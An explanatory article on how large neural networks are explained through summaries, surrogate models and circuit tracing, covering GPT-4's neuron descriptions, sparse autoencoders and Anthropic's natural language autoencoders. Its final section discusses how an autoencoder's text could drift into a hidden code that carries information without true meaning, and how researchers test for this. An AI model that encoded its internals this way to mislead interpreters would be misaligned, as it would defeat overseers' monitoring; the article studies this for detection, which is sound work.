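# Summaries, surrogate models and pathway analysis: three ways to explain large neural networks, and where each misleads

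## What the three kinds of explanation are and what each gives up

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. There can be billions of weights, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the network answers as it does. Explaining a network means giving an account of its behaviour that a person can follow. The field of explainable AI works on such accounts, and one branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, studies the computation inside the network.

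Researchers have three main ways to explain a neural network, called the target network. They can write a summary, which is a short description, usually in words, of what the network or one of its parts does. They can fit a surrogate, which is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the network's outputs. Or they can use pathway analysis to trace how the network produces an answer internally, which gives them a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections. Each of these explanations is much smaller than the network, so each omits something. An omission can matter a great deal and still hardly show up in a test, as the following invented example shows.

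### A network with two neurons

Suppose a lender uses a network to decide on loans. Each application has three yes-or-no entries, a, b and c, with 1 for true and 0 for false. When c is false, the network approves if a is true, and when c is true, it approves if b is true. Entry c is true in 2% of applications, while a and b behave like independent fair coins.

Two neurons can compute this rule. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Here the function turns any negative sum into 0:

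h₁ = max(0, a − c)

h₂ = max(0, b + c − 1)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

The network approves when the score is above 0. Without the flag, h₁ equals a and h₂ is always 0. With the flag, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ equals b. A neuron's activation is the number it produces on a given input. Neurons that process the same input in parallel, as h₁ and h₂ do, form a layer. Large networks have dozens of layers, each with thousands of neurons.

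Researchers can use ablation to find out what a component does. They replace its activation with zero, an average or the value from another input, and see how the output changes. In the loan network, setting h₁ to zero makes the network refuse every unflagged applicant. Replacing h₁ with 0.5, its average over unflagged applications, instead leaves the score at exactly 0, on the line between approval and refusal. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a different replacement value may lead to a different circuit for the same network and task.

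Activation patching is a more targeted experiment that takes three runs. The clean run uses the original input, and the corrupted run uses an input that lacks the signal of interest. In the patched run, the researcher copies one component's activation from one of these runs into the other and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If two unflagged applicants differ only in a, swapping h₁ between their runs flips the decision, while swapping h₂, which is 0 in both runs, changes nothing. If two flagged applicants differ only in b, swapping h₂ flips the decision and swapping h₁ changes nothing.

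A patch can mislead by changing the answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Copying h₂ = 1 from a flagged application into the run of an unflagged applicant with a = 0 raises the score to 0.5, and the network now approves, although h₂ plays no part in ordinary unflagged decisions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a subtler case that Makelov and colleagues constructed in 2024, in which the patch changed the answer through a route that was dormant before the patch.

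### What a transformer adds

In the loan network each neuron has a plain meaning. In large networks, a feature, meaning a pattern of activation that stands for one concept, seldom coincides with a single neuron. Much of the work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes as the idea that features are directions in the space of activations. A direction is a particular weighted mix of many neurons. Large networks also seem to hold more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition and makes the features hard to separate.

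Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Every component takes its input from this list and adds its output back to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons between the layers of attention heads, work on one position at a time. At the end, the network computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the higher the probability the network assigns to that token coming next. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) write the final state of the stream as the sum of the starting list and the output of every attention and MLP layer. Setting aside a rescaling at the end, a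 researcher can use this sum to work out how much each component added to a particular logit.

Even a small transformer has many connections to trace. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and each of these components feeds every component downstream of it. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections, treating each head and each layer as a single unit. Dividing the model into neurons or features would give far more.

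### The loan network explained three ways

The obvious summary of the loan network is "approves when a". It agrees with the network on the 98% of applications that are unflagged and on half of the 2% that are flagged, or 99% overall, but for flagged applicants it is no better than chance.

A surrogate comes out of an explicit trade. Researchers choose a family of simple models and look for the member g that makes

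L(f, g) + Ω(g)

as small as possible. Here f is the target network, L measures how far g's outputs stray from f's over a stated set of inputs, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. A global surrogate has to imitate the network on all inputs. A local surrogate has to do so only near one input, and *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives a well-known version of the formula in which L depends on a neighbourhood of that input.

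Let L be the share of loan applications on which a decision tree disagrees with the network, and let Ω add λ for every split. The best surrogate is the tree with the lowest L + Ω. For a tree with one split, on a, this total is 0.01 + λ. A two-level tree that splits first on c, then on a for unflagged applicants and on b for flagged ones, matches the network exactly and has a total of 3λ. The exact tree has the lower total only if λ is below 0.005. For λ between 0.005 and 0.49, the best surrogate is the single split on a, which omits the flag. Whoever sets λ therefore decides, perhaps unknowingly, whether the explanation includes the flag. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which a single model for mixed data follows the dominant group and under-represents the minority, even while it fits the aggregate well.

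Many procedures grow a tree one split at a time, choosing each split by how much it alone improves the prediction. A split on c alone improves nothing, because the approval rate is 50% with or without the flag. Such a procedure therefore starts with a, and the resulting tree needs five splits instead of three to be exact.

Makou and colleagues' working definition of a circuit is a small part of the network, made up of some components and some of the links between them, that on its own achieves much of what the whole network achieves on a task. Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much performance remains. Suppose they trace the loan network on unflagged applications only and find the path from a through h₁ to the score. This circuit reproduces all of those decisions but contains neither h₂ nor b. On flagged applications h₁ is always 0, so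 the circuit refuses everyone and agrees with the network half the time, which no further testing on unflagged applications would have revealed.

| Explanation | All cases | Unflagged | Flagged | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary "approves when a" | 99% | 100% | 50% | b and the flag |
| Tree with one split, on a | 99% | 100% | 50% | b and the flag |
| Two-level tree starting with c | 100% | 100% | 100% | how the network computes the rule |
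| Circuit traced on unflagged cases | 99% | 100% | 50% | b and h₂ |

### Fidelity, faithfulness, completeness and coverage

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the target network on a stated set of inputs. The percentages in the table apply the same measure to the summary and the circuit. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the process by which the network reaches its output. The two-level tree, for example, has perfect fidelity, but it describes a procedure that checks the flag and then only one of the other two entries. The network instead computes h₁ and h₂ for every application and adds them. A different network could make the same decisions in every case by starting from a and reversing the answer whenever the flag is on and a and b disagree. The tree fits both networks equally well, so its fidelity is not evidence of which one is running.

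The circuit has the opposite strengths. It is faithful about unflagged applications, because the path through h₁ decides them. But it is not complete, because a complete explanation includes every part that contributes to the behaviour, and the circuit omits h₂. Whether this matters depends on the explanation's coverage, the set of inputs for which someone claims it holds. Omitting h₂ is fine if the researchers claim the explanation only for unflagged applications, but if they claim it for all loans, it is wrong about some of them.

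*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a completeness test in which the researcher replaces the internal variables outside the explanation with values drawn from a baseline distribution. The loan circuit would pass if none of the test inputs were flagged. The paper also recommends pairing such tests with inputs designed to expose alternative mechanisms. This is sound advice, but the tester needs some idea of what the alternatives might be. Researchers often don't state whether they assume their explanation is complete. *Position* (2026) lists completeness among the assumptions behind causal claims from activation patching, along with the assumption that a patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.

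Writers in the field do not use these words consistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats fidelity and faithfulness together and, for explanations that can simulate the network, defines faithfulness as how closely their outputs match the network's. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. That definition is easy to test, and many users want prediction. However, the two-level tree is equally faithful to both loan networks under this definition, and it would not show an engineer where to look to repair the handling of flagged applicants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness in terms of the model's underlying reasoning and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds. Nobody can observe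 that reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness in this sense is a proxy with its own assumptions.

The gap between matching outputs and matching reasons also appears in real models. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, warns that a surrogate can predict as well as the original without relying on the same reasoning, and suggests comparing explanations of the two models on the same inputs. Chlenski and colleagues did a similar comparison, but between eleven language models rather than between a complex model and a simpler surrogate. They measured how well one model's confidence in its answers to yes-or-no reading questions tracked another's. Then they deleted the prompt one sentence at a time and measured whether the same deletions affected both models. The median r², the share of variation in one model that another accounts for, was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45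 for the effects of the deletions.

Part of that gap exists because many models get the questions right. It narrowed when the researchers compared cases with the same correct answer, and it reversed when both models had answered correctly. Deleting sentences also shows only which inputs matter to a model, not how the model processes them.

Circuits do describe the inside, but they have a related problem, because many of them can fit the same behaviour. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models of the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters (weights and similar trained numbers). The task was always to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and only the rarity of the tokens varied. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but their parts were largely interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of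 the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

The circuit's accuracy also depended on the scoring method, rising by up to 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only those the search had chosen. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports 3,209 valid circuits in a sub-network with layers of three, three, three and one units. A circuit with a good score is therefore one arrangement that can perform the task, and further evidence is needed to show that it is the mechanism the network uses.

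### Explanation as lossy compression

*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that better methods will remove these omissions. An explanation translates a computation into terms that people use, and also compresses it. Too much information overwhelms readers, which limits how much an explanation can contain. A picture may carry more than a paragraph, but the limit for any given form stays the same as networks grow. Anything short of a full listing of parameters and activations loses part of what went into a prediction, and Sarkar concludes that the explanation must lose more as the number of parameters rises.

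The premise that bigger networks hold more has experimental support. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that transformers trained on synthetic sequences could store about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, with capacity growing roughly in line with size. At that rate, a network with a billion parameters could hold about 3.5 billion bits. A 300-word summary takes up about 16,000 bits as plain text, so the network could hold around 200,000 times as much as the summary. With ten times the parameters, the ratio would be ten times larger. These figures describe storage capacity, and a given answer may not depend on everything the network stores.

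Rao (2025) proves a version of the argument mathematically in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If an explanation is simpler than the network by more than a fixed constant, it must give a different output on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the network's function, contradicting the assumption that the network is that much more complex.

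The theorem guarantees at least one error but doesn't establish how many there are or whom they affect. It also concerns the function from inputs to outputs, regardless of how many weights compute it. If a network with a billion weights computed the loan rule, the function would be no more complex, and the tree with three splits would still be exact. Rao proves more generally that a function of low complexity has an error-free explanation of equally low complexity. Sarkar's argument therefore holds for a complete account of the internal computation, which gets longer as the network grows, but parameter count is a poor guide to how much an explanation of the outputs must leave out.

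A complicated network can also behave simply on some of its inputs. Rao shows that, at a given level of complexity, the worst-case error of the best local explanations is on average no greater than that of the best global one. The loan network is an example, since one split is exact for every unflagged applicant. Rao also claims that a local explanation needs very few bits even in a large neighbourhood, but the proof leaves out the bits needed to store the function's values there, so the weaker result about error is safer. Sarkar makes a similar concession about people. An employee who says that the bus was cancelled has explained being late perfectly well without listing every cause, because the question was narrow.

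*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons why circuits may become harder to find as networks grow: more components can combine in more ways, superposition may be more severe, and a single output may depend on many heads across many layers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, tested this on six models with between 160 million and 7 billion parameters and found no steady rise in the number of attention heads that had to be removed before a model lost 80% of its performance. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, the number was five, two and three for the three Pythia models, from smallest to largest, and one for each of the three models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. On repeated random sequences, it was 22 and 28 for the two larger Pythia models and no more than six for any Qwen model.

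Venkatesh credits a design in which groups of attention heads share some of their weights, but acknowledges that the two model families also differ in training data and recipe. The largest model in the study is small by current standards. A count of indispensable heads shows where removing heads breaks a network, but not what those heads compute.

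## One-sentence descriptions of the neurons of GPT-2

A summary can cover a single part of a network instead of the whole. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI released a short description of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). GPT-4, a more capable language model, wrote the descriptions. It also scored them, because there were too many for people to check by hand.

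A typical description is "days of the week" or "color-related words". It covers the kind of text that activates the neuron, but not how that activation affects the rest of the network.

### How GPT-4 described and scored a neuron

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) explains the OpenAI team's procedure. The team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each from GPT-2's training data through the network and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, listing each token with its activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the pattern.

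The team then gave the description, without the activations, to GPT-4 in a second role, as a simulator. The simulator read new excerpts and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate at each token. The score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. The score depends only on the pattern of the activations, not their size, so a simulator that predicted half the real activation at every token would still score 1.

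Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", and GPT-4 describes it as "the word 'stop'". The simulator reads two excerpts, "We don't stop for lunch" and "The soup was still warm".

| | We | don't | stop | for | lunch | The | soup | was | still | warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

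Both rows have an average of 1. The top of the fraction is 70 and the two sums under the root are 90 and 58, so r = 70/√(90 × 58), or about 0.97. Adding a third excerpt, "The bus stop was closed", lowers the correlation over all 15 tokens to 0.65, because the simulator predicts 10 at "stop" while the neuron stays at 0 throughout. The description is equally wrong with or without the third excerpt, but the error can't be seen from the first two. The OpenAI team did find a real "don't stop" neuron, and their list of contributions credits Leo Gao with discovering it and with first noticing that the descriptions were too broad.

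The team also devised a causal score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out as a formula. The researcher replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the network runs, and measures how far its predictions of the next token move. The score is

1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

where D is the average distance between the altered network's predictions and the original ones. D(average) is the distance when the researcher replaces the neuron's activations with their mean. A description scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the mean. This test is expensive, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

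### Most descriptions scored badly

OpenAI reported in its announcement of the paper that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the "vast majority" scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. A correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variation in a neuron's activations, and a correlation of 0.147 accounts for about 2%.

The thousand best descriptions scored between 0.83 and 0.98, and Lee and colleagues found that most of them were for neurons in the first few layers. Scores fell in deeper layers, and fell sharply when the team applied the method to larger models. OpenAI added that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones.

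A low score may mean that the neuron does something no short phrase can capture, that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern, or that the simulator misapplied a good description. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scores of this kind don't separate the quality of a description from how interpretable the thing described is. GPT-4 is partly responsible for the low scores, since OpenAI found that people wrote better descriptions.

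Lee and colleagues tested whether descriptions improved when the model writing them saw the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, instead of a number beside every token. With the weaker GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the average score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the change made no significant difference, and the average stayed near 0.12. These scores came from a GPT-3.5 simulator, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

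Descriptions can do much better with human raters than with the simulator. Five of the paper's authors looked at activations on OpenAI's website and rated descriptions of neurons that had originally scored above 0.35. The descriptions GPT-4 wrote with the original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5. Descriptions produced the same way for neurons from the same pool scored only 0.23 with the GPT-3.5 simulator. The simulator's weakness may explain part of that gap, but a description can also look right to a reader and predict poorly when the neuron activates.

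### What a good score can hide

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the method where it seemed to work best. Roughly 1,700 neurons, about 0.6% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The researchers checked a random 300 of these for two kinds of error.

To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. It activated 64% of the time. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. It covered only half of them. The neuron described as "days of the week", for example, activated on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

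F1, a single measure that combines the two results, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contained real information, but far less than you would expect from a score of 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a weak response to an unrelated word was as much of an error as a strong one. Correlation gives more weight to strong activations, which may explain some of the difference.

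Scoring a description on a small sample of text can miss its errors. GPT-4's score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years.

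Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the network's answers, using activation patching on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from the same prompt about 2000 should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Since one neuron might be too small a unit, they also patched groups of neurons whose descriptions concerned the same concept: numbers, verbs, expressions of time or locations. These concepts covered 80,000 descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities.

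On most tasks, the neurons picked out by GPT-4's descriptions had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons described as relating to numbers had somewhat more effect than random ones. Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences, and these had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and they found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the network's behaviour in the expected way.

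The third group had an advantage because the researchers selected it using the test inputs. The result doesn't make GPT-4's descriptions false, since they concern what activates a neuron. But an engineer who relied on them to decide which neurons to edit would usually do no better than by picking neurons at random.

The wording of the descriptions can also be ambiguous. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and others follow the pattern of "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether that second description includes question marks, so a simulator and a person may interpret it differently.

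### The BERT illusion

A description can also match all the evidence and still be wrong if the evidence comes from only one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in 2021 in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The sentences that activated a neuron most could share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different but obvious theme in another. Each dataset made the neuron appear to encode a single simple concept, when it actually encoded something more complicated. The same happened with weighted combinations of neurons.

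Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the fact that any common dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to both football scores and chemical formulas. A researcher who searches sports reports will call it a football neuron, and testing that description on new excerpts from the same source won't expose the error. Bolukbasi's team therefore recommended using several datasets.

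GPT-4's descriptions can have the same problem, since the original and test excerpts both came from GPT-2's training data. OpenAI acknowledged that even a high-scoring description might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it captures only a correlation. Such a description therefore covers only the kind of text the researchers searched, although readers can't tell that from a phrase like "days of the week".

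### From neurons to sparse features

One response was to stop describing single neurons. Bills and colleagues themselves searched instead for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, alternating between writing a description for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the description better. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for neurons. However, the procedure selects for a high score and does not ensure that the network uses the directions it finds.

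In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used principal components to choose directions in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, without reference to any description. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each further component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The most important components did better than the most important neurons on two measures of completeness, and people found them easier to interpret. A few components captured much of the variation and strongly affected what the network did. This is good evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for AlexNet, but AlexNet is small and old, and components chosen for variance may not suit a language model with far more concepts than neurons.

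The most widely used alternative for language models is the sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is the activation of that feature on the current input, and c is a constant. In a standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

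where x̂ is the reconstruction and no f can be negative. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. The dictionary is much longer than the list of neurons, so football scores and chemical formulas can have separate entries even if they share a neuron. A description of either entry then has less to cover. The difference between x and x̂ is a part of the network's activity that no feature description covers.

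This requires many more descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, would need tens of millions of them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its method could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

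Sparse features can still be hard to describe well. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note that some features respond to several concepts, and others to patterns so specific that the language model writing the descriptions misses them. A typical failure is the description "variety of words on variety of topics".

### Evidence from weights and outputs

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed two methods that use more than a feature's activations. Both rely on transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with sparse features. In a transcoder, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number set by the weights. Researchers can therefore find strongly connected features without running text through the model.

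Their first method, WeightLens, uses the weights to find tokens with an unusually strong connection to a feature, either directly or through earlier features. It then runs each candidate token through the model and keeps those that activate the feature. Because WeightLens doesn't need a dataset, it avoids the bias that comes from searching one kind of text. It also doesn't need a language model to write the description. For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, its results matched or exceeded those of earlier methods. It can't describe a feature for "stop" after "don't", because no single token reliably activates that feature.

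The second method, CircuitLens, handles features that depend on context. It takes 100 excerpts from across a feature's range of activations, not just the highest, and uses the attention heads to identify which earlier tokens contributed. It hides the other tokens, so "don't" would remain visible beside "stop". It also groups the excerpts by the internal components that activated the feature, which can separate two concepts that share one feature. A language model still writes the final description and can get it wrong.

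This evidence about inputs doesn't show what a feature is for. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might prepare the network to capitalise the next word or might count sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) therefore also looked at how a feature changes the model's logits, its scores for the next token. If a full-stop feature raises the logits of capitalised words, capitalisation becomes the better explanation. This method is most informative for features that affect the output directly, because a feature that mainly feeds later layers may show little effect on the logits. Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat their output evidence as optional because it can be noisy and they have no way to validate it.

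Other researchers have used AI agents to do the investigation. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes a system built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that samples the whole range of a feature's activations and looks for similar texts that don't activate it. The system can also change the feature's activation while the model writes to see how the text changes, and it can revise its description after a poor score. The search for near misses is meant to find cases like "bus stop", which the original method would find only by luck.

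### Scoring beyond the top activations

Better evidence helps little if the scoring method can't tell a good description from a bad one. Huang and colleagues wrote test sentences from the description itself, which can catch false positives. Summarize and Score, a method Atkinson and Feucht explain, has a language model write texts that fit the description and measures how much more they activate the neuron than unrelated texts do. This would catch the error about "2001", but it can't reveal activations that the description omits.

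Detection scoring can count both false positives and false negatives. A language model reads the description and a mixture of excerpts, then tries to pick out those that activate the feature. This takes less computation than predicting a number for every token, because the model makes only one judgement per excerpt. The result still depends on which inactive excerpts are in the mixture. If none of them contains the word "stop", the description "the word 'stop'" will pass even if the feature responds to only some uses of the word.

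Human evaluations have often had a simpler flaw. In studies of image networks, researchers usually show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, the share of the neuron's activations that the description covers. If a neuron responds to lizards but not to cats, the description "animals" still fits every top image.

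In separate work in 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed sanity checks for scoring methods. They drastically altered the labels that record which inputs contain a concept, and a method failed if its score barely changed. Many common methods failed, but correlation across all inputs passed. The original score for GPT-4's descriptions was also a correlation, but the OpenAI team calculated it from ten excerpts, half of which it chose for their high activations. The checks therefore don't show that a correlation measured on so small and selective a sample is reliable.

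Measuring the correlation across a full dataset is expensive, since having people label 50,000 images for one description would cost about $600. A small random sample would cost less, but concepts are often so rare that it would contain no examples. Oikarinen and colleagues used an image-recognition model to guess which images would be most informative, showed those to people more often, and corrected the final estimate for the uneven sampling.

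They also allowed for mistakes by the people doing the labelling, who were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of images and two out of three people report seeing it in a particular image. A majority vote would accept this, but by Bayes' rule the probability that the concept is there is only about 15%:

(0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15

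If all three people report it, the probability is about 66%. The two techniques together cut the evaluation's cost from about $90,000 to $2,160, according to the final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (2026).

The researchers used them to compare five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks. The best correlations were only about 0.2. The most successful method, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", and was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two more recent methods use large language models, and one of them, MAIA, can generate and edit images to test possible descriptions. Neither did better than the simpler methods. The researchers attributed this partly to the two methods' focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which led to overly specific descriptions.

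## Written accounts of Claude's internal states

A description of a neuron or a sparse feature has to fit every input that activates it, while other summaries describe the network's state at one token of one input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for producing such summaries at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, translates an activation, meaning the content of the residual stream at one token after a chosen layer, into a few short paragraphs of English. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

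### How the autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the target network. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The researchers insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The second model, the activation reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the verbalizer's text alone. For the three Claude models used to measure the method's progress, the activations came from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network.

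Training minimises the reconstruction error

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the real activation, z is the text the verbalizer writes for it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h from that text. The team first rescales every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than returning the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

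The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, because it produces separate words that can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

In the loan network, an explanation can omit an important neuron and still have a high FVE. The network's two neurons produce (1, 0) on 49% of applications, (0, 1) on 1% and (0, 0) on the remaining 50%. Suppose the verbalizer reports only whether h₁ is on, and the reconstructor returns (1, 0) if it is and (0, 0) if it isn't. Without the rescaling, L is 0.01 and the average squared distance from the mean is about 0.26. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.01/0.26, or about 0.96, even though the text never mentions h₂, the neuron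 that decides every flagged application.

A language model has never seen an activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer writes nonsense at first. The team therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage that breaks off at a random point and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

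Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of training steps adds roughly the same amount, so each further gain takes more steps than the last. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Why the text need not be true

The formula for L has no term for what the text means. For the loan network, a verbalizer could write "the applicant owns a boat" for (1, 0), "the applicant is a dentist" for (0, 1) and "the applicant is left-handed" for (0, 0). It could also use three strings of random letters. Once the reconstructor had learned either code, the error would be zero and the FVE would be 1, although the network has no information about boats, dentistry or handedness.

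In early experiments without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The warm start prevents this by giving the verbalizer a readable style to begin with. The team also adds a penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point.

To check for a hidden code, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. But the quality of the writing declined steadily during training, and the team thinks enough further training would probably produce a code.

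The warm start also brings in Claude's guesses about what a language model attends to, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B that tested how much these guesses matter. An NLA that started from deliberately implausible summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from normal summaries. A language model acting as judge rated 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The objective therefore barely distinguished the two NLAs, although one made plausible claims about ten times as often.

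### The Russian replies

The explanations can still be a useful source of hypotheses. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the NLA explanations for one of these conversations, the Anthropic team found references to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

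In all five conversations examined, each of which switched to a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before it appeared, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The verbalizer was therefore unlikely to be naming languages at random.

The team suspected that some of the examples used to train Opus 4.6 were faulty, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. The model would have learned from such examples to guess a user's "real" language from slight hints. The team searched the training data and found some. This strongly supports the general reading, because the faulty data existed independently of the NLA's output. It doesn't confirm the individual sentences in the explanations, and the team advises against relying on them.

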